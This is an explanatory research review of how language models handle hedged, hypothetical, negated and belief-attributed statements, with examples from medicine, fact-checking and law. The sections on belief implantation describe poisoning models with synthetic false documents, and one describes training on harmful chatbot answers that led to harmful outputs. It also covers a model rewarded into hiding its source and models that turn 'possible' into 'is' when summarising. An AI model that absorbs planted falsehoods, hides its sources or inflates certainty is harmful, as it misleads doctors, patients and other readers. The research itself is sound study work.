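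*S* = −log P(ending | beginning),

averaged over the pieces of text in the ending. In every model, average surprise rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. A program that only counted how often word sequences occur in 2.6 trillion pieces of text could not separate the four kinds, so the models had learned more than which phrases are common.

Probability is still a crude measure, because it also depends on which words tend to occur together. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, while "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is only odd. But "microscope" and "research" often occur together, and in pairs like this the nonsensical sentence tends to get the higher probability.

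In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead looked at the models' activations, using a form of linear probe, a simple test of what information the activations contain. A linear probe uses a single direction in the activations and checks whether sentences of one kind lie further along it than sentences of another kind.

The researchers computed such directions much as Itai and colleagues computed theirs for declining to answer. They used the activations at the final full stop of paired sentences from *Shades of Zero*, such as one about baking a cake in an oven and another about baking it in a freezer. If **v** is the direction from impossible to probable, and **x** and **y** are the activations for two new sentences, the method picks the first sentence as more probable when **x** · **v** > **y** · **v**.

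In models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability, sometimes by a lot, at distinguishing every pair of categories in three other collections of sentences. They also handled the pairs like "microscope" and "traveler" reliably. Results for smaller models were mixed, and sentence probability was better at telling probable events from inconceivable ones.

The original impossible sentences broke laws of physics, while some in the new collections broke laws of biology, for example by describing a person born with wings. The directions still worked, so they probably capture something more general than violations of physics.

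Models learn to recognise nonsense first, then to tell probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble with the last distinction and tend to call unusual events impossible.

### How closely the models match people

People don't always agree on what is possible, so Lepori and colleagues tried to predict how many would choose each category. These are some of their examples, with predictions based on Google's Gemma 2 9B:

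| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability is nearly useless in these examples, while the internal directions reflect that five days is a borderline case. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, but the directions also predicted people's answers better than sentence probability did across the full sets of sentences.

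A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, Lepori and colleagues added the directions to two small models' activations while the models were completing sentences. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When pushed towards the impossible, it produced "song" and "video game". This looks like the intended effect, but the same kind of push made Llama 3.2 3B complete a sentence about treating a wound with "Japanese" or "French", which looks more like a damaged model than a description of something impossible. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

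So models of a modest size already represent fairly well whether an event could happen. Representing whether a text asserts that the event did happen is a separate ability. "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights" and "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" describe the same plausible event, so a direction that separates plausible events from implausible ones need not separate these two sentences. A model could represent plausibility very well and still treat the second sentence as a statement of fact.

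### Choosing between "may" and "must"

Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can choose the right epistemic modal, such as "must" or "may", for the evidence they have. In one of their stories, a toy is in a red, a green or a blue box. If the story rules out the red and green boxes, the toy must be in the blue one. If it rules out only the red box, the toy may be in the blue one.

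They wrote 150 stories and gave them to eight open models from 2024. The stricter score counts a pair of stories as correct only if the model chose the right word both when the evidence settled the matter and when it didn't. These are half of the results:

| Model | Single answers right | Both answers in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
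| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

Qwen2 7B's two scores imply that it chose the same kind of word in both stories about 98% of the time, so it wasn't using the evidence. The larger models did use it, and Qwen2.5 72B made few mistakes.

All four model families did better when the right answer was "must" than when it was "may". They therefore erred more often when the wrong word turns a possibility into a certainty, which is the worse mistake. If two boxes remain, "it must be in the blue box" is false, whereas if the toy must be in the blue box, "it may be in the blue box" is still true, only weaker than it could be.

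In a second experiment with "know", "believe" and "doubt", Li and colleagues similarly found that models were better at reporting facts than beliefs. Setting the stories in a counterfactual situation made little consistent difference. The gap between small and large models suggests that current models would do well on stories this simple.

### What could a program learn from text alone?

Text from many authors contains claims that are true in one author's view and false in another's. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved that in some cases even an ideal learner can't work out meanings from text alone (*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*).

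The learner has no access to the world, but it can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answer is always correct. These answers are a generous stand-in for the hints that real text provides. For example, programmers write checks such as "assert x == 3", which are usually true because programmers want their checks to pass. The learner succeeds if a finite number of queries about each expression lets it determine, in every context, whether two expressions have the same value.

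If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner always succeeds. To learn "2 + 6", it can go through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and use that string's position as the meaning. "5 + 3" leads to the same position, so the learner assigns both expressions the same meaning.

The learner can fail when values depend on context. Suppose a language has a secret number *m*, which may be infinite, and a statement that is true whenever a number *n* in the surrounding text is less than *m*. If a learner has tried every *n* up to 1,000 and always found the statement true, it can't tell whether *m* is infinite or 1,001. If the statement is still true for larger values of *n*, the learner remains uncertain, because *m* could be finite but larger than any number tried.

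An appendix extends this to possible worlds in two ways. In one, a single author considers several worlds possible and asserts only what holds in all of them, which is how "must" works. In the other, many authors each believe in a different world, and the learner hears that two sentences match if they match in any of those worlds, which is how "might" works. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the single author's text is no harder to learn from than before, but that with many authors even an infinite number of questions isn't enough.

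The example for the many-author case needs only two worlds. Sentence A is false in both, and sentence B is false in the first. A and B have the same truth value in the first world, so the learner gets the answer that they match. That answer doesn't show whether B is true in the second world. If it is, "might B" is true while "might A" is false.

The proof that a single author is easier to learn from contains a mistake, so it doesn't show that models trained on the web, which has many authors, are at a disadvantage. The proof assumes that if "must" gives the same result for two sentences, the sentences have the same truth value in every world. Suppose the author considers two worlds possible, and "it's raining" is true only in the first and "it's windy" only in the second. The author is sure of neither, so "it must be raining" and "it must be windy" are both false, even though the original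 sentences differ in both worlds. A single author's text therefore leaves the same kind of gap as text by many authors.

Knowing one sentence that is true in every world would close the gap in both versions, because the learner could compare any other sentence with it. A match in every world means that "must" holds, and a match in at least one world means that "might" holds.

The main result, about the secret number, is sound but has little bearing on real models. It requires the learner to make no errors across infinitely many contexts. If no number in the text exceeds a million, a learner that keeps halving the range needs only about twenty questions. Merrill and colleagues also state that they prove nothing about natural languages. Their work shows that there are limits to what can be learned from text, but it doesn't explain why the models of 2024 misread "might", which larger models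 can evidently learn to use correctly from text.

### How to tell whether a model believes something

Researchers studying how models learn from false claims first need a test of belief that a model can't pass just by repeating the claim. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures the depth of such beliefs in three ways. One of its false claims is that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

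- **Use in other tasks.** They ask for code for a smart oven, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and see whether the answer assumes hotter ovens.
- **Resistance.** They tell the model that somebody trained it on something false, or have another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They train probes on ordinary true and false statements, then check on which side the new claim falls.

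Researchers in one study implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. When they put a claim in the prompt, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. They then tried synthetic document finetuning, further training on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that were all written as if the claim were true. After training on 40,000 such documents, the model's belief usually survived every challenge, unless the claim was blatantly false.

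A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the model "really" believes the law.

Ordinary truth probes classed most of the implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, still detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues examined one of the stricter probes and found that it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. Models may store an implanted claim a little like a supposition, but this is a guess based on one probe. The researchers also found that the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they think the probe may have relied on this difference.

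Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translate the activations in a model's middle layers into words and count how often "false", "wrong" and similar words appear. These words appeared often when an ordinary Qwen3 8B with a false fact in its prompt processed an answer based on that fact. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from.

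This is how a model should treat a doubtful text in a text-grounded task. Sutradhar and Roger instead wanted a model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the matching fact between the markers before each document. Training on 10,000 facts raised the belief rate from 9% to 86% on simple questions about facts the model had never seen, and the words for falsehood largely disappeared from the middle layers.

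The researchers then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt as its source. This raised the measured belief rate further but, as they warn, a model can learn to stop mentioning its source without believing anything more deeply.

They also asked models whether things like Hogwarts are real or fictional, and calculated

separation = average P("real") for real things − average P("real") for fictional things.

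The model trained on thousands of facts tied to its prompt kept most of its ability to tell what is real from what is not, but models that had each learned one false fact from many documents lost that ability. Teaching a model a single falsehood can evidently weaken this ability on claims well beyond that falsehood.

### Warnings that hardly work

*Believe It or Not* tests whether labelling documents as false keeps models from believing them. Each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the implanted belief only for the most blatant falsehoods. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, however, the models easily spotted the notice and recognised the documents as false.

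In *Negation Neglect* (May 2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues made up six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated documents that reported it as true, then added several sentences before and after each one saying that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

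They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, including some designed to detect models that merely repeat it. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in its prompt | 15.3% |
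| Training on documents with warnings and the correct facts | 39.9% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the rise in belief, and putting reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much either. Yet the same model could interpret the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt.

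Adding the correct facts, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, substantially reduced belief in the false claims, but the belief rate was still 39.9%. Belief persisted most for the more plausible claims.

Four other labels worked no better, including one that called the claim fictional and one that gave it a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, the belief rate rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every label.

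Putting the denial inside the sentence did work. When the documents contained sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the belief rate was 0% for that claim and 7% for the other claim tested, that an invented man called Brennan Holloway is a dentist. After training on repeated denials, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist in open questions but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank, because it had learned to associate him with the word. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict the words about dentistry, the belief rate for this claim fell to 1.6%.

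Models also handled plain "not" best in the Zogloxian test. The four other labels were all outside the sentence that made the claim, so these results don't show whether a model trained on "Ed Sheeran may have won" would learn that he might have won or that he did.

The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, and it applies to behavior as well as facts. Another Qwen model was trained on examples of harmful chatbot answers with a warning not to answer like that. It started giving harmful answers about as often as a model trained without the warning, though not every model did this.

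### Why the warning gets lost

The experiments show that models lose the distinction between hypothetical statements and facts in training, not in reading, but they don't show why. The way training works suggests part of an answer.

Training rewards a model for predicting each next piece of text. If a document consists of a warning *w* followed by a story *s*, training tries to reduce

−log P(*w*) − log P(*s* | *w*).

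A model can reduce the second term by learning that this story follows this kind of warning. It can also learn the story itself, which makes the text easier to predict with or without a warning. Nothing in the documents favours the first solution over the second. But if every sentence reads "Sheeran did not win", learning that he won would make the text harder to predict.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to predict documents without believing the claim in them. They trained a model on the documents with warnings and on answers to 150 questions in which it denied the claim or didn't mention it. The model rejected the claim but predicted the documents as well as a model that believed the claim, with an average error of 1.12 in both cases. But when the researchers removed the 150 answers and continued training on the documents, the belief quickly came back.

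They conclude that models have a built-in preference for treating such claims as true. That describes the result well but doesn't really explain it, and they leave the origin of the preference to later work.

Two smaller findings fit the idea that a model stores a story when it has no other way to predict it. In a short experiment left out of the paper, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and didn't train the model to predict that paragraph. The model learned none of the belief, even though it was still trained on whole documents. Presumably it could take the story from the message without storing it. *Believe It or Not* also reports that training a model explicitly to pretend that the documents are true no longer implants the belief. So some kinds of framing do stop a model from learning the belief, though nobody has shown that they work for the same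 reason.

If models learn stories and lose the labels, why don't they think that Hogwarts exists? Readers of *Negation Neglect* raised this at once, and the replies are mostly conjecture:

- **Other texts describe fiction as fiction.** Many ordinary sentences state that Harry Potter is the hero of a series of books and films. In an unpublished run, as one of the researchers recalled, half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it in ordinary sentences, and belief in the more outlandish claims fell to almost zero.
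- **Broad training punishes confusion.** A model that learns from the whole web also has to predict thousands of accurate reports about who won the race. If it favours Sheeran everywhere, it does worse on those. A model trained on a narrow set of documents has much less to lose.
- **Some stories resemble known fiction.** One researcher trained Kimi K2.5 on an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model sometimes recalled the event while reasoning, then dismissed it as the plot of the film *San Andreas*.

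The earthquake example suggests that a model's estimate of how plausible a claim is can keep it from accepting a false claim when labels fail to. This protection is unreliable, because the story of Sheeran's gold medal is highly implausible, and the large Qwen model treated it as false before training but not after.

The training method may matter too. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters and left the model's original ones unchanged, as is common when finetuning with limited compute. Changing the number of added parameters made no difference, but training all of the model's parameters, or mixing the documents sparsely into its original training data, might.

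None of these experiments shows that the same preference caused the older reading errors, in which models treated "might have fought" as "fought". In the Zogloxian test the models failed with the sentence in the prompt, a setting in which the models in *Negation Neglect* did well.

Retracted scientific papers would be a good natural test, because a retraction usually adds a notice above an otherwise unchanged text. *Negation Neglect* reports some rough early checks, which found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but acknowledged the retraction when asked about the paper itself. The checks couldn't establish whether the model had ignored the notice or had learned the findings from copies without one.

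## What do these errors mean for checking claims, medical records and legal texts?

A doctor's note might record that a patient denies chest pain, that her sister had a heart attack at 45, and that the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's cholesterol stays high. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) gives a similar one-sentence note as an example of what a program has to read correctly before it can reason about a patient. If a hospital uses a model to turn such notes into a table, and the model drops "denies", "sister" and "if", the table will list chest pain, a heart attack and a statin prescription, none of which this patient has.

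As with the database of political movements, nobody could spot the mistake from the table alone, and the next reader may be another program that never sees the note. Storage formats can make the loss permanent. According to Stinard, OMOP, a standard format for medical research data, leaves negated conditions out of its list of a patient's conditions. Several systems that organise medical facts for models to search also discard the difference between "patient has diabetes" and "rule out diabetes". (Doctors write "rule out" when they suspect a condition and want to test for it.)

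Fact-checkers, science writers and lawyers depend on words that mark a statement as hypothetical as much as doctors do, but researchers have studied some of these fields far more than others.

### False claims with a hedge in front

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, tested what happens when somebody adds a hedge to a false claim about the climate. They used three small models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V2 16B. For each model they kept only the claims it had correctly called false, between 110 and 181 of them. Another model then reworded every claim in six ways, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

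| Wording | Invented example | Claims the models no longer called false |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Sea levels may be falling. | 19–23% |
| Probability | Sea levels could be falling. | 25–33% |
| Condition | If the satellites are right, sea levels are falling. | 17–22% |
| Belief | It is believed that sea levels are falling. | about half |
| Question | Sea levels are falling, aren't they? | 15–16% |
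| Vague source | Some experts say sea levels are falling. | 18–24% |

Overall, the models changed their verdict in about 25% of cases. The researchers counted any response other than "false" as a change, even when a model just repeated the statement, so the 25% is not the share of claims the models called true. Every claim started out as "false", so an unstable verdict could only move away from "false". The researchers don't describe testing a neutral rewording, such as swapping in a synonym, which would show how much of the 25% comes from instability.

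It is harder to say whether the changed verdicts were mistakes. van de Sande and colleagues take no position, because a hedged sentence has different truth conditions from the claim inside it. "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true. "Sea levels may be falling" is false given everything scientists know, but it could be true given only what the speaker has read. A question doesn't assert anything. So the large effect of belief wording may be the most defensible result, even though it looks like the worst.

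The researchers also warn that if hedges change an automatic checker's verdict, people can get false claims past it by adding "it is believed", but that if hedges never change the verdict, the checker will flag people who are only discussing a false claim.

Much of the difficulty comes from asking for a single verdict of true or false. A checker could instead give two answers, for example that some people do believe sea levels are falling, but that sea levels are not falling.

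The researchers also asked the models to rate, from 1 to 100, how often people make each kind of statement. Oddly, the higher a model's rating, the more likely it was to have dropped the "false" verdict. For GPT-4o mini, each extra point raised the odds by about 7%. The link was much weaker for the other two models, so it doesn't explain much.

### Beliefs that models correct when they should record them

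Suzgun and colleagues studied belief wording on a larger scale with KaBLE, a test first described in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). It has 13,000 questions built from 1,000 statements, half true and half falsified, and the final study covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports the main averages. In that article, "newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and those released after it, so even these are now old.

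| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge a false "I believe" than a true one | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop in accuracy for "Mary believes" | 1.6% | 15.5% |

In the third row, a user writes "I believe that *p*" and asks "Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is "yes" whatever *p* is. When *p* was false, models often corrected the user and denied that the user held the belief. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that GPT-4o's score fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from above 90% to 14.4%. Adding "really" to the question ("Do I really believe") cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%.

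This is roughly the reverse of the Zogloxian error, in which models turned a possibility into a fact. Here, a model correctly treats a claim as false but omits that someone believes it. Given a psychiatrist's note that a patient believes her neighbours are poisoning her, a model could record the poisoning as an event or leave out her belief. Nature Asia points out that a patient's false beliefs often matter for diagnosis and treatment.

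KaBLE's question is also a strange one. Hardly anybody states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, so a model might reasonably guess that the user wants to know whether the claim is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation on ten newer open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They added one instruction to the question and measured accuracy on false claims, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

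| Instruction | Accuracy on false beliefs |
|---|---|
| Must check the fact | 37.2% |
| None | 48.3% |
| May check the fact | 56.8% |
| Must not check the fact | 80.7% |

So a large part of the failure was confusion about the task. The models' written reasoning fits this. When they checked the claim in their reasoning, they got 25.1% of the false beliefs right, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. The gap between true and false claims also varied with the verb, from 50 points for "I vaguely remember" to 28 for "I believe" and minus 14 for "I seriously doubt". The five largest models did well with "I am 80% confident" but lost between 18 and 48 points on false claims when the user was "100% confident".

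Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed frontier models, and a score of 80.7% still leaves many errors on a simple question. The right answer is always "yes", so an instruction that made models more agreeable would raise the score. Still, their explanation is convincing, and it makes KaBLE's headline number a poor guide to how models read documents. Records and witness statements are mostly about other people, and newer models correctly acknowledged 95% of false beliefs attributed to a third person.

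Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, recommends that a system first register the belief and then check the fact. The same two-part answer would help with the climate claims.

### Six ways to mention a disease

Medicine has the most developed scheme for separating hypothetical statements from facts. Researchers give each mention of a medical problem an assertion status, which records how the problem relates to the patient. A widely used collection of hospital notes from 2010 has six of these statuses, and *BRIDGE* (2025) still uses them to test language models.

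In *Beyond Negation Detection*, Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a small Llama model they trained on notes from the same collection. The scores are again F1, but they count mentions instead of words.

| Status | Example, shortened | Mentions | GPT-4o | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient became hypoxic overnight. | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| Absent | There was no evidence of diarrhea. | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
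| Possible | The stroke was likely embolic. | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | One or two tablets as needed for pain. | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 |
| Conditional | He gets short of breath on one flight of stairs. | 148 | no separate score | no separate score |
| Someone else's | His mother had a heart attack in her fifties. | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 |

"Conditional" here describes a problem that the patient really has, but only in certain circumstances, such as the man's shortness of breath on the stairs. An "if" sentence about a disease the patient might develop later counts as hypothetical. Even people find the two hard to separate, and the best score any of the tools reached on conditional mentions was 0.599.

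GPT-4o scored 0.901 overall, but labelling every mention "present" would already be right 68% of the time, and GPT-4o did worst on the statuses that matter most for hypothetical statements. Training helped a lot with "hypothetical" and much less with "possible".

There are reasons to discount the comparison. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kocaman and colleagues work for a company that sells this kind of software. Privacy rules also stopped them from sending the original notes to OpenAI, so they disguised the medical terms first, which may have made the task harder for GPT-4o.

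Newer models score higher on similar work, but their results rarely include a separate score for each status, such as hypothetical. In *Decoding Complications*, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 96.5% on stroke registry entries, measured against labels that two clinicians had agreed on. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) reports about 97% to 98% for diagnoses and patients' condition at discharge. One error was listing a patient's stents as coronary when the note didn't give their location. If only a few percent of the mentions in such tests are hypothetical, a system could misread many of them and still score 97%.

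The best recent evidence on how models handle "possible" comes from *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026). In the experiment, a model added a possible diagnosis to the record of each of 300 hospital stays, where nothing else mentioned it. Other models then summarised the stays. Gemma 4 26B, the main summarising model, repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it doesn't. It almost always kept the hedge, presenting the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of the summaries.

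That is a good result for a fairly small model, and much better than the older reading test would suggest. But a diagnosis can do harm even when a summary mentions it only as a possibility. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of these appeared in the summaries, and five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The usual measures of summary quality didn't detect any of this.

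### Summaries that sound surer than their sources

Models seem more likely to lose hedges when they rewrite text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report in which lung disease was one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. In a small Qwen model's paraphrase, lung disease became the cause.

To see how common this is, Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and rewrite scientific findings as newspaper reports. GPT-5.4 mini then compared the certainty of each rewrite with the original. These are the results for three of the larger models, all of which have newer successors:

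| Model | News: certainty changed | News: certainty rose | Radiology: certainty changed | Radiology: certainty rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Most of the changes to radiology text made it sound more certain. In news text, GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so not every model tends to overstate certainty.

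These percentages include slight shifts, so they don't mean that half of all hedges disappear. People also disagree a good deal about which of two sentences sounds more certain. The automatic judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did (correlations of 0.47 and 0.34), but neither figure is high. In whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed, though the researchers haven't properly checked that measurement against human judgement.

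Small shifts can add up when one model rewrites another's text. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences on the first paraphrase and 40% by the fifth. A medical record that programs repeatedly summarise could shift in the same way. Asking the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, reduced changes in the news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. The main effect was to even out the increases and decreases in certainty, so "possible" could still become "is" in an individual patient's record.

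Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true and weaken those they treat as doubtful, as the work on knowledge conflicts might suggest. They found no meaningful connection. They think the models may be imitating how journalists write, or that later training may have made them sound decisive.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured a related error in 4,900 summaries by ten older models. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the source, such as a result about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while Claude models did so least often. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were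 nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by expert human writers. Warning a model against inaccuracies could make broad conclusions more common. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% with a plain request to 67% with the warning.

Published research shows signs of the same thing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words stayed level. The timing is consistent with an effect of language models, but authors may have changed their habits for other reasons.

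### Legal texts

Lawyers routinely write about situations that may never have happened. A contract sets out what follows if a party fails to pay, and a complaint lists what the plaintiff alleges. When a US court decides whether to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset, it normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, then asks whether the law would offer a remedy. The judge may therefore describe at length how a company hid a defect, even though nobody has proved that it did.

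This last case is particularly hard for a model that extracts facts, because the sentences contain no "if" or "allegedly". The assumption may appear only once, pages earlier. A program that splits long documents before a model reads them could put the assumption in a different piece from the sentences that depend on it.

No known test measures whether language models keep assumed facts in legal texts apart from established ones, though such tests may well exist. Belem and colleagues name law as a field for later work. Dolan warns that a model which confuses belief with knowledge could misinterpret testimony, but KaBLE doesn't test this directly. Its questions are about whether Mary believes something, but a court also needs to know that her belief doesn't prove that what she believes is true. The older test with "allegedly", which most models failed badly, is closer to the legal problem,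 but its sentences describe everyday events, such as Mike working all night.

The medical results may not apply to legal texts. Radiologists hedge in a small set of stock phrases, whereas an assumption in a judgment can apply to everything that follows it. Until somebody runs a test on legal texts, a law firm can only learn the error rate by measuring it on its own documents.

### How a small error rate fills a table with false entries

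Suppose a hospital uses a language model to search 1,000 notes for patients with a certain condition. In 200 of the notes the patient has it, and the other 800 mention it only hypothetically, for instance in advice about what to do if it develops. The model finds all 200 real cases but misreads 10% of the hypothetical mentions as real.

The model therefore flags 280 notes, of which 200 are true cases and 80, or 29%, are flagged wrongly. Its supplier could still truthfully advertise 92% accuracy, because the model read 920 of the 1,000 notes correctly.

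If *T* notes record the condition, *H* mention it only hypothetically and *e* is the misreading rate, the share of flagged notes that are wrong is

*eH* / (*T* + *eH*).

| Misreading rate | False entries | Share of flagged notes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 29% |
| 1% | 8 | 4% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 0.4% |

The share of flagged mentions that are wrong depends on the mix of notes as much as on the model. The 2010 collection has 445 hypothetical mentions and 8,622 present ones, so the same 10% misreading rate would make only about 0.5% of the flagged mentions wrong. The danger is greatest for conditions that doctors often mention without finding them. Stinard gives pneumonia and diabetes as examples.

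*Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* compared two models on real notes. They found almost the same share of the true symptoms, 86% for Llama 3.3 70B and 87% for gpt-oss-120B, but 37% of the symptoms Llama listed were wrong, compared with 11% for gpt-oss. The published scores don't show how many of these errors came from hypothetical mentions, and some surely had other causes.

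### How to test a system before relying on it

The most informative test items are pairs of sentences that differ only in the qualifying word, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient may have pneumonia". The system should record the disease for the first and a possibility for the second. It should get credit only when it handles both correctly, so that a system that always gives the same answer scores zero. The test should include "if", "would have", "rule out", "denies" and mentions of relatives' illnesses, because a model that handles one of these may fail on another.

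Each item needs several runs, but agreement between runs doesn't prove that the model read the item correctly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4, chose phrases such as "very likely" to describe another program's predictions. The models usually chose the same phrase every time, but the phrases matched the numbers poorly, especially when describing how uncertain a prediction was.

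Real documents also contain abbreviations, copied paragraphs and hedges a page away from the claim. A system that detects "may" in invented test pairs could still miss a question mark after a diagnosis in a hurried note.

The number of items matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose a system makes no errors on *n* independent items. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

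(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A model that makes no errors on 50 test sentences could still have a true error rate of about 6%. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 sentences with no errors. Repeating the same 50 sentences 60 times, or writing 60 close variants of each, doesn't meet this requirement, because any sentence type missing from the 50 will also be missing from the 3,000. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a hospital system with a million hypothetical mentions in its files would have about 1,000 false entries.

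At that level of precision, errors in the answer key matter. Stinard, a physician, checked 120 of the questions in *ClinicalBench* and found that 56% of the reference answers were defective. A program had written most of them, and it had treated "history of" heart failure as meaning that the condition was over, when doctors usually mean that it is chronic. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a plan for a study of prostate cancer, has a sensible procedure for handling this problem. Whenever the model and the human annotators disagree, a third reviewer who hasn't seen either answer goes back to the source. The researchers then record whether the source was ambiguous, the annotator was wrong or the model was wrong, which is the only one of the three that a better prompt can fix.

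### Which safeguards help?

One common safeguard is a second model that compares each entry with the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a prompt for such a checker, which has it judge whether a clinician would understand the patient differently from the note than from the recorded conversation. One example of an error in the prompt is a note that treats a diagnosis as established when the doctor was still evaluating it. As the title indicates, these checkers are better at confirming what is in a note than at noticing what is missing. If a note drops the word "possible" from a diagnosis, the disease still appears in the source, so a checker that only looks for the disease will approve the entry. The checker has to determine whether the source states that the patient has the disease. The prompt's wording also needs testing, given how badly the passage-checking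 prompt for news questions backfired.

A simpler program might help with the checking. *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds uncertain sentences in scientific articles mainly by matching patterns of words. Its accuracy was 0.808, higher than that of the language models it was compared with. That is far too low for it to work alone, but it could send every entry whose source sentence contains "may", "if" or "rule out" to a person, and it probably wouldn't make the same mistakes as a language model.

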